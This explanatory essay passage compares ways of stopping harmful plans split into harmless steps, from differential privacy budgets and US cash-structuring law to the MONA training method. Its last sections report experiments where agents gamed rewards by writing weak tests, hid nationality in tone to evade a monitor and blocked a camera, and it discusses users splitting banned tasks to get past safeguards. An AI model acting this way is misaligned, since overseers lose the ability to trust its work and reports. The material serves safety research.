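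In *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*, Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2017) built a database guard against answers that make a secret seem more likely without proving it. The guard keeps an estimate of what each user believes and refuses any question whose answer could raise a belief past a set limit. In their simplified model of lung cancer, every patient has a 5 per cent chance of the disease. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Suppose no user may become 50 per cent sure or more that Carl, who smokes, has cancer. A researcher may ask about Carl's mother and learn that she has it, which raises Carl's risk to 45 per cent or a little more. The guard must then refuse a question about his father, because the answer could raise the risk to 60 per cent. If the researcher had asked about the father first, the guard would have answered and might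 have refused the question about the mother.

### A budget for answers

With differential privacy, the data holder adds random noise to every answer and limits how much all the answers can reveal in total, rather than working out which answers are dangerous together.

Survey researchers ask embarrassing questions using a simple form of blurring, the method that Glukhov and colleagues adapted. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails, she tells the truth. On heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have done the embarrassing thing say "yes" three times in four, and everyone else says it one time in four. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If a fraction *p* of respondents have done it, about 1/4 + *p*/2 will say "yes". If 40 per cent say "yes", *p* is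 about 30 per cent.

The general definition compares two databases, *x* and *y*, that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* of answering questions is *ε-differentially private* if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*].

One person's record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. In the coin survey, that factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

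This ε measures the privacy loss from one answer. If the researcher asks the same person again and that person flips new coins, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from someone who did it as from someone who didn't, and the total privacy loss is ln 9, exactly twice the loss from one answer. A researcher who began with even odds would be 75 per cent sure after one "yes", 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Dwork and Roth prove that privacy losses always add up in this way, even when the questions differ.

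The keeper of the data can therefore set a budget for total privacy loss. If the budget is 1 and each answer uses 0.01, the database gives 100 answers and then stops. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this. An odometer shows the total privacy loss so far, and a filter halts the process when the total passes the limit. *DDUO* (2021), which describes software that tracks these losses, notes that the simple sum remains valid even if the analyst chooses the privacy loss for each answer after seeing the earlier ones. Anyone who splits a forbidden question into pieces will also want to use the earlier answers to choose the next piece.

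Simple addition often overstates the loss. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022), in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, give a sharper formula from earlier work. It allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and puts the total for *k* answers at

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

If each of 1,000 answers has a privacy loss of 0.01, adding the losses gives a total of 10. The formula gives about 1.8 if the keeper accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Calculating the best possible total is hard when the losses differ, but anyone can find a safe upper limit by adding them, a shortcut that an auditor doesn't have.

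The budget works because computer scientists first settled what counts as harm. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* (2011) describes how the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. No useful database can achieve this. Suppose someone knows only that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even if he isn't in it. Differential privacy aims only to limit the extra risk a person runs by being in the database.

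Because the keeper adds the noise, they can calculate how much each answer increases that risk without knowing who is asking or what the asker already knows. An analyst can't increase the privacy loss afterwards, as Dwork and Roth put it, "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking". Most splitting attacks depend heavily on the skill of whoever combines the pieces, but here that skill doesn't affect the guarantee.

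It is hard to see how to set a similar budget for help towards a weapon. Differential privacy compares a database with and without one person's record, and dangerous technical knowledge has no such record to remove. It consists largely of general facts, which differential privacy is designed to let people learn. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. They don't count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. A budget for dangerous knowledge would have to restrict general findings of this kind.

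Blurring is also less useful outside statistics, because a slightly inaccurate average is still worth having, but a chemist can't do much with a slightly inaccurate procedure. The value of a technical answer also depends on what the reader already knows. Glukhov and colleagues adapted a leakage measure from differential privacy that gives a unit for multiple-choice questions with known answers, but there is no agreed unit for how far an answer advances an open-ended project. Without one, nobody can measure how much each answer contributes or tell when the total has reached a set limit.

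Even when people agree on the unit, they still have to decide how large the budget should be. Google, Microsoft, Apple and the US Census Bureau all use differential privacy, yet the University of Washington's *Lecture 26* lists the choice of ε as an open challenge and says that practical applications tend to favour accuracy over privacy. The US standards agency, NIST, has said that a lack of standards makes the technique harder to use well, and in 2025 it published guidelines for checking vendors' promises.

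### Seeing, linking and describing the steps

A rule on histories can fail if the history it works from is incomplete. Schneider's two-state automaton stops messages only if it recognises every way of sending one, and he warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The Chinese Wall has the same weakness, because Brewer and Nash's system counts only information that the analyst opened on the computer. If a friend at Oil Company-A tells the analyst its plans over lunch, the system will still let her open Oil Company-B's files. Someone misusing an AI system can likewise take part of a plan to another company's model, or to a library.

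One reply is that a monitor doesn't need to see the whole history if it controls a step that the plan requires. If it can't tell whether a program has read the secret file, it can block all the program's messages as if it had. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless message, and it is again a rule on single steps. The less of the history a monitor can see, the closer it comes to the single-step rules it was supposed to improve on.

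Judging a whole history also requires knowing which steps the same person took. Brewer and Nash insist that their rule apply to a person across all programs, since otherwise an analyst could open two competitors' files by using a different program for each. Guarnieri and colleagues assume that each user has a single account. Both are reasonable inside a financial firm, which knows its analysts by name. A public AI service may be able to identify its users only by account, and as Sun and colleagues proved, even a complete record can't show whether someone is combining the answers from two accounts.

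Differential privacy offers a way around this. The keeper can set one budget for the data and count every question against it, whoever asks, so users gain nothing by pooling their answers. But honest users all share that budget too. If it allows 100 answers and 100 researchers take one each, the next researcher gets none. An AI service with millions of users would use up its budget almost at once.

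Knowing something about how histories can overlap makes a shared budget go further. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a country in which every hospital publishes a score based on its overnight patients. Nobody can spend a night in more than 365 hospitals in a year, so at most 365 scores count against the budget for any one patient, even if there are 1,000 hospitals. This saving depends on knowing a firm limit on what one person can do, and few such limits are known for the users of an AI system.

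Finally, someone has to describe the harmful whole. The method in *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) checks a batch of past questions against a "forbidden view", the part of a database that should have stayed confidential, which somebody must specify first. Guarnieri and colleagues need a list of secrets and a model of how facts about one patient bear on another. This looks like a serious objection to the whole approach. Designers turned to categories because nobody could list all the dangerous plans, and a rule on histories seems to require such a list.

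Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall suggests that a rule may not have to anticipate every abuse. It forbids an analyst from combining inside knowledge of two competitors, so it covers even abuses that nobody had thought of. But Brewer and Nash could take their conflict of interest classes, which group competing companies, from the business sectors in stock exchange listings. There is no comparable list of which ordinary skills, materials and answers become dangerous together.

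A broad description also catches innocent people, because honest and harmful plans can produce the same history. Booking a room, ordering a cake for thirty and sending a dinner invitation could be preparation for a surprise party or for a retirement dinner that the guest of honour knows about. An accountant who reads a confidential file and then emails a colleague leaves the same record as a spy. If nothing in the record separates the two, a rule on histories must either allow both or forbid both, as a rule on steps must.

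## The view that the law can forbid the splitting itself

The accountant and the spy leave the same record but have different intentions. A monitor has only the record, but a court can hear witnesses, read letters and decide what someone intended. A legislature can therefore make it a crime to divide a plan to get around a rule, even if every piece is lawful. The United States did this in 1986, when it outlawed *structuring*, or breaking up cash transactions so that each stays below the sum that triggers a report.

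### Four rules for one pile of cash

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using banks more. Under the Act, a bank sends the Treasury a currency transaction report whenever someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Investigators can search these reports, which are not accusations of wrongdoing.

Suppose Rosa, who runs a market stall, has $27,000 in cash. If she deposits it all on Monday, the bank files a report and she probably hears no more about it.

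She could instead deposit $9,000 in cash at each of three branches of the same bank on Monday. Each deposit is under the limit, but the bank may have to add them up. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the official online text of US regulations, all of a bank's branches count as one institution. The bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. Cash deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day, so deposits of $4,000 on each of Friday night, Saturday and Sunday count as $12,000 on Monday.

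The duty to add transactions together depends on what the institution knows. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, has ruled that a money-transfer firm had to add the cash a customer gave to two of its agents on one day. The duty applied because the firm knew about both transactions, even though neither agent knew about the other's.

Rosa could also pay $9,000 into one bank on Monday, another on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday. The adding rule covers one bank and one day, so none of the three has to file a currency transaction report. But the offence of structuring can still apply. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, quotes the definition, under which a person structures if they carry out cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days" for the purpose of evading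 the report. Rosa has committed a crime if she spread out her deposits for that purpose, but not if she did it because her insurance doesn't cover her for carrying more than $10,000. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives a maximum prison sentence of five years, or ten if she was breaking another law at the same time or the deposits were part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

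Someone still has to notice the splitting, so a fourth rule requires banks to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks as if it might involve a crime, typically for sums of $5,000 or more. If Rosa puts $11,000 on the counter on Monday, then takes $2,000 back when she hears about the form, the teller might report it. If the bank she uses on Tuesday also reports her, FinCEN will have both reports, and an investigator who searches for her name can see a pattern that neither bank could see.

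But if all three tellers see an ordinary deposit, FinCEN has no reports to connect. According to the manual, a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may not be structuring, and the bank should look at the account's history before deciding. Some splitting leaves clearer evidence, such as groups of consecutively numbered money orders in the same handwriting that total just under a threshold.

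### The threshold since 1970

The regulation still set the limit at $10,000 in August 2026. According to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), nobody has updated it since Congress passed the Act, while prices have risen roughly eightfold. Banks filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports in 2025. The committee cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 per cent of such reports.

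That figure means that collecting records in one place is only part of connecting them. It doesn't prove that the other reports were useless, since investigators have no reason to look up most honest traders, and the reports may deter people from banking criminal cash at all. In a House debate on reducing the number of reports (Congressional Record, 1994), a speaker called those on lawful transactions "the chaff in which the kernels of illegitimate transactions hide".

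Several proposals would raise the limit. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would set it at $30,000. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that FinCEN had left the change out of a related rule proposal. By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). With a $30,000 limit, Rosa could deposit all her cash at once without a report and would have no reason to split it.

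Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold. Blankenship (2026) explains in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Anyone who wanted to move $27,000 through them unreported would need at least 28 transactions instead of three. A lower threshold makes splitting more laborious and easier to spot, but it also subjects many more people with ordinary business to reporting. Courts can also block such orders. The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) describes a recent defeat for the government.

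### What Ratzlaf had to know

Congress needed two attempts to settle what prosecutors must prove. Before 1986 the duty to report fell on the bank alone, and courts disagreed about whether a customer who split a sum had broken any law. One man turned about $185,200 into some 21 cashier's cheques, using several names, some of them false. An appeals court held that he could be guilty of concealing facts from the government. Other courts threw out similar charges because no law prohibited customers from splitting their cash.

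Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code, the structuring offence, filled this gap. A Senate committee explained its scope with two examples. Someone who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cheques to keep the banks from filing reports is liable, but someone who splits $2,000 into four lots of $500 is not, because a single $2,000 transaction would not have needed a report.

The test case arose from $160,000 that Waldemar Ratzlaf lost at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque for the whole amount without a report. It then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought eight cheques for $9,500 each from different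 banks and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks, he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each and cancelled when the bank said it would have to file a report.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough, and the jury convicted him. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government also had to prove that he knew structuring was illegal.

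They relied mainly on the word "willfully". The criminal penalty applied to anyone "willfully violating" the law, but section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that. Lower courts had also read the word as requiring an intention to disobey the law when they applied it to neighbouring reporting duties.

The government argued that nobody structures cash innocently, so proof of the purpose was proof of a guilty mind. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, gave several counterexamples. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, rather than a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might make small deposits because he fears that reports will attract burglars, or because he wants to hide his wealth from a former spouse.

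Ginsburg also pointed out that the law often lets people split transactions to avoid a tax. In 1862 Congress put a two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more, and the Court later said that a man who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by writing two $10 cheques. At the time of Ratzlaf's case, people could give $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day and stay within the yearly limit on untaxed gifts.

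Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, rejected these comparisons. He argued that people are expected to arrange their affairs around the thresholds in tax law, but that the cash rule exists only to give the government information, and splitting defeats it entirely. He added that ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse, and that anyone who deliberately avoids a report already knows that the law regulates cash. He doubted that the shopkeeper would be guilty if she had a genuine business reason for her deposits.

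The Justice Department's *2033. Structuring* describes how the ruling disrupted prosecutions across the country. Investigators generally had no evidence that defendants knew structuring was a crime, so prosecutors had to drop many cases, and people already convicted went back to court. Congress removed the word "willfully" for structuring offences completed after 23 September 1994. Since then, the government has had to prove that the defendant split the cash, knew about the bank's duty to report and intended to prevent the report. Ginsburg's shopkeeper therefore has no defence if she splits her cash only to avoid an audit.

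### Whose money the government took

Besides prosecuting people for structuring, the government can seize the money and keep it through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over property that doesn't require anyone to be charged with a crime. Investigators need only show a judge probable cause to seize the money, but to keep it, the government must show that structuring more likely than not occurred. The 1986 legislation allowed forfeiture without proof of willfulness, so the extra protection in *Ratzlaf* had applied only to people facing criminal penalties.

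The inspector general who oversees the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined how this worked in practice. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) started with 431 investigations from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized property mainly for structuring, using civil procedures. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 and dropped five that did not belong. In another 23, the documents did not reveal where the money came from. That left 278:

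| What the auditors found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Illegal source of money, or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful source, but with tax violations | 21 |
| Lawful source, with no crime found except the alleged structuring | 231 |

In the last group, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 a case. Most owners of lawfully earned money were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

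The auditors read interviews from 229 investigations. In 141 of them, the owner knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted deliberately keeping below $10,000. Many of these people had probably committed the offence as Congress defined it, so the IRS had not misidentified structuring in 91 per cent of its cases. The figures show that the offence mostly caught people who were hiding cash but no other wrongdoing. However, the sample covers only cases in which structuring was the main ground for seizure, so it may have left out many drug dealers and fraudsters whose money the government took on other grounds.

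The auditors also found reasons to doubt some of the cases. Investigators relied mainly on transaction patterns to get warrants and usually spoke to the owners afterwards. Of 235 sets of documents used to justify seizures, only six included an earlier interview with the owner. In 54 investigations, owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. The files showed that investigators had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of these.

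The patterns were sometimes odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 68 of the 235 sets of documents, the owner had also made cash transactions above $10,000. In 87 sets, the owner had split a sum within a single day, so the bank had added the pieces together and filed a report anyway.

Rosa's purpose is supposed to determine whether she is a criminal or a careful stallholder. But at the time of seizure, investigators mostly inferred purpose from the deposits, which are the same in both cases. Owners could dispute the inference in court, but of the 252 whose money was lawfully earned, only one took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Some US attorneys' offices had promoted "quick hit" seizures, which the government could settle by negotiation before moving on to the next case. State and local agencies that took part could ask for up to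 80 per cent of the proceeds.

In October 2014, shortly before the New York Times reported on the seizures, the IRS decided to stop pursuing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, outside exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they dropped to 22 in the 2015 fiscal year. The agency later wrote to about 1,860 owners, telling them they could ask for their money back.

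But the IRS did not accept that it had broken the law. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes Richard Weber, then head of IRS criminal investigations, as replying that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. Weber was right about the statute, but the auditors objected that the forfeiture programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises and had found none in these 231 cases.

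Congress wrote the restriction into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal some crime other than structuring. The IRS must promptly notify owners, who can ask for a court hearing on whether there was probable cause. These limits apply to IRS seizures, and structuring lawfully earned money is still a crime.

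The 2019 Act makes seizures fairer but also harder. The structuring offence is useful to investigators because they can prove it without finding the drug deal or fraud behind the cash. They lose part of this advantage if they have to find that crime before they can seize anything. A law against splitting catches people with nothing serious to hide unless it also requires proof of the larger plan, and splitting makes that plan hard to find.

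### Many small thefts

Theft law adds up amounts without a fixed period such as the bank's business day. Section 223.1 of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, grades theft mostly by value. It lets a court total the amounts from thefts "committed pursuant to one scheme or course of conduct", whether the thief stole from one person or several.

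Suppose a man steals a $40 item from each of 15 shops. Under the Code's original figures, a simple theft of less than $50 is a petty misdemeanour, and one of more than $500 is a felony. If the prosecution shows that the 15 thefts were one scheme, the court can add the amounts together, and the $600 total makes the crime a felony. The same rule lets a court add up the small amounts taken in a salami fraud.

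This rule is much less troubling than the structuring law. Every theft in the total is already a crime, so adding them up can increase a thief's punishment but can't turn an innocent person into an offender. That also means the rule offers little help with plans whose steps are all permitted. The Code doesn't say how close together the thefts must be, but a prosecutor has to show what connects them. It is harder to show that 15 thefts were one scheme if the thief steals whenever he is short of money than if he worked from a list of shops he drew up in advance.

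### Three tests for one transaction

Tax courts have more experience with steps of different kinds. A taxpayer may reach a result through a series of transactions, each taxed less than the direct route would have been. Under the *step transaction doctrine*, a court can tax the whole series as one transaction.

The yearly limit on untaxed gifts gives a simple example. Suppose that the limit is $10,000 for each recipient and that a mother wants to give her son $20,000. She gives him $10,000 and gives the other $10,000 to a friend, who passes it on to the son. American courts have used three tests to decide whether such steps belong together:

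- **Binding commitment:** was there already a legal obligation to take the later step when the first one happened? If the friend had signed a contract to pass on the money, the answer is yes. If the mother simply trusted her, it is no.
- **End result:** did the parties intend the steps from the start as parts of one plan to reach a particular result? Here they did, with or without a contract.
- **Mutual interdependence:** would the earlier step have been pointless without the later one? The mother had no wish to make her friend richer, so her gift to the friend makes sense only if the money reaches the son.

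A court that joins the steps will treat the mother as having given her son $20,000. The binding commitment test gives the most predictable results, but it is also the easiest to avoid, since people can leave their promises unwritten. The end result test covers more plans but requires evidence of what people intended. Under the interdependence test, a court can look at the steps themselves and ask whether anyone would have taken one without the others. Courts don't always agree on which test to use, and the choice can determine the outcome of a case.

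Intending all the steps doesn't always make them one transaction. A mother who gives her son $10,000 on 31 December and $10,000 on 1 January may have planned both gifts together, but the tax code counts gifts by calendar year, and the majority in *Ratzlaf* regarded splitting gifts this way as legitimate. A court has to know what a rule was for before it can decide that splitting has defeated the rule.

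The doctrine also has milder consequences than the structuring law. It mainly makes people pay the tax they would have owed on the direct route. A mistake can be expensive, but the doctrine doesn't by itself send anyone to prison. But it works after the event, when the authorities can examine the whole series of steps and still collect the tax. With a plan to build a weapon, connecting the steps afterwards might help convict someone but wouldn't undo the harm.

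### Which kinds of splitting the law reaches

These rules join steps either by adding amounts or by finding a connection between them, usually a purpose. How far each one reaches depends on which method it uses:

| Rule | What joins the steps | Amounts | Functions | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a day's cash | A total over $10,000 that one institution knows about | Yes | No | No |
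| Structuring offence | The purpose of evading a report | Yes | Only for people who help to split the cash | No |
| Totalling thefts | One scheme or course of conduct | Yes | Only if each step is a theft | No |
| Step transaction doctrine | A commitment, an intended result or interdependence | Yes | Yes, for tax | No |

Suspicious activity reports don't fit neatly into the table because they don't connect the steps of a plan themselves. They can collect evidence of any kind of splitting that passes through a bank, including shell companies and false invoices, but an investigator has to recognise the plan.

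None of the four rules covers someone who combines pieces of knowledge. The colleague who worked out Ana's age from two averages moved no money and took nothing from anyone. A law could forbid gathering facts for a harmful purpose, but courts would have to infer that purpose from reading and asking questions, which honest people do even more often than they deposit $9,000.

A test based on purpose also requires a person who had that purpose. The casino employee who took Ratzlaf round the banks became a defendant in the same case, and the structuring law covers anyone who helps another person split cash to evade a report. A helper who knows nothing of the plan lacks that purpose, so an organiser who keeps each helper ignorant protects them from the law and perhaps protects the plan from discovery. AI agents raise a further difficulty, since an agent can split a plan without anyone intending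 to evade a rule. A test of interdependence is more promising here, because an investigator could ask whether the agent's steps made sense without one another, whatever the agent or its user intended.

AI companies write rules for their users too. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred people from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy barred them from bypassing its safeguards to obtain harmful outputs and from coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. Neither had a clause specifically about splitting a banned task into permitted requests. Both banned harmful uses such as creating malware, and someone who gets malware written in ten pieces has still used the service to create it. It is less clear that this person has bypassed a safeguard, since the model may have been supposed to answer every request.

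A company could remove the doubt with a clause modelled on section 5324, forbidding users to divide a task to evade its restrictions. The clause wouldn't help the company find people who do this, and the usual penalty, closing an account, is far weaker than prison. It might still be useful when the record contains evidence of the user's purpose. In 93 of the 235 sets of documents that the inspector general's auditors read, investigators had used interviews with bank staff, who might remember a customer taking back cash after hearing about the report. The equivalent for an AI company would be a record of a user asking for a whole task, being refused and then asking for it in pieces, although a network administrator whose legitimate request was wrongly refused might do the same.

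## The view that the planner must be constrained, not the steps

An investigator who sees all of Rosa's deposits can recognise structuring because people have been splitting cash deposits for decades. A tax court can spot a disguised gift for the same reason. Human wrongdoers mostly hide the parts of familiar crimes. Rules on histories and laws against splitting both rely on someone recognising the whole after collecting the parts.

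An AI system more capable than its overseers might form a plan that they wouldn't recognise even with a complete record of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Top players could see the whole board, but the move baffled them and at first looked like a blunder. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant.

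Go has exact rules about who has won, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Most tasks have no such rules. If an agent that runs a business does something baffling and the reported profits rise, it may have found a better way to trade or a way to make the accounts look good. Better rules on steps or fuller records do little to help overseers who can't tell the difference. On this view, they should instead remove the planner's reason for making such plans, or its ability to carry them out. In a blog post about the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah ask whether people can prevent bad behaviour they know they won't notice, and answer that they can in "particular cases and ways".

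Move 37 supports a weaker claim than the argument needs, since the experts did eventually understand it, though not in time. If a plan does irreversible harm, that delay may be bad enough.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. In *multi-step reward hacking*, at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the reward. This definition is close to that of a decomposition attack, except that no user has to want the result.

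Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step depends on what follows it. At step *i*, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each *r* is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A step that earns nothing by itself is worth taking if it raises later rewards. It can do that by improving the later work or by spoiling the way someone measures it.

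MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It leaves the later rewards out and favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the step's immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

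Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with a higher reward the more tests the program passes. The overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8, and the program then earns 0.6. Easy tests get 0.7, and the program then earns 1. With γ at 1, ordinary training is based on the totals, 1.4 and 1.7, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, only the 0.8 and 0.7 count when the agent chooses which tests to write, so it learns to write thorough ones, even if the overseer never realized that easy tests would raise the later reward. But if the overseer had given the easy tests 0.9, the agent would have learned to write those under MONA too.

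Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state and reward. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same scores for each step. Any difference in the results therefore came from whether later rewards counted.

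The programming experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, with instructions to act like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem, and another model checked that each test was valid and correct. Nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. One problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass them all. Ordinary training taught the agent to write tests of this sort. The agent earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

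In the loan experiment, the agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the agent hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's when the applications were otherwise identical. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the agent's scores fell sharply. The MONA agent's scores barely changed, and it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

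This result is weaker evidence about evading monitors than it appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead could put one block in front of the camera and then score by pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single block as intended, while agents trained with a longer horizon learned to obstruct the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but they could still find a horizon at which it did the task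 well without obstructing the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model decide each loan from the rewritten application, and rewarded the rewriting according to how the decision turned out. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone. MONA therefore depends on the overseer judging whether a plan seems good, and fails if the overseer waits to see how well it works. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked how far approval can depend on results before the protection fails. He reproduced the grid experiment and extended it to approval learned by a model.

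Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, so MONA had no stable collusion to prevent.

These tests are small and artificial, and the ones with language models had only two steps. But they show that scoring every step isn't enough by itself. The agents in ordinary training also received a score for each step, but still learned to use an acceptable first step to set up a bad second one.

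### What MONA gives up

An agent that can learn only what an overseer finds promising will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. How much is lost depends on the overseer's forecasts. If they were perfect, a MONA agent would learn the best possible plan. If they describe how an expert would continue from each point, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Both results rest on the assumption that training works perfectly.

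The designer must also decide what counts as one step, because MONA does not prevent cheating that fits inside a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write a program that listed the expected answers to its own tests. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, they might have to be very small.

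Even with MONA, an agent can stumble on the start of a harmful plan because that start also looks good in the short term. A model may also pick up aims from other parts of its training and pursue them even though MONA never rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think better monitoring is more valuable, and present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow.

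MONA also constrains only an AI planner. If a person splits a forbidden task into questions and asks a model to answer them, the person is the planner, and the model's training does not change that person's incentives.

### Limits on side effects

Designers can also restrict what an agent is able to do. They can forbid certain actions, but this is another category-level rule, and Farquhar and colleagues note that there are usually many ways to do the same thing. A limit on side effects instead restricts how much the agent may change the world, whatever it is trying to do.

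*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes the aim as avoiding changes that "permanently and irreversibly damage the agent or the environment". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) proposes *relative reachability*, a way to measure such damage without listing every kind. It is based on how easily the agent could still reach each possible state of the world. If the quickest route to a state takes *N* steps, the state's reachability is γᴺ. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73, one five steps away scores 0.59, and one that the agent can never reach scores 0.

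Suppose a cleaning robot is three steps away from a state in which the room is clean and a vase is on the table. If it moves the vase to a shelf, it will need five steps, so that state's reachability falls by 0.14. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach that state, and reachability falls by 0.73. The penalty averages these losses over all states, measured against how reachable each would have been if the robot had done nothing.

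*Attainable utility preservation* instead measures how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, and penalises any change in that ability, whether a gain or a loss. An agent that obtains a password as one innocuous step in a plan has lost no options, so relative reachability does not penalise it. But the password may make the agent much better at several other goals, and attainable utility preservation penalises that gain. It can therefore discourage an agent from quietly gathering access, even if nobody knows what the access is for, but it also discourages an honest agent from installing a program it needs.

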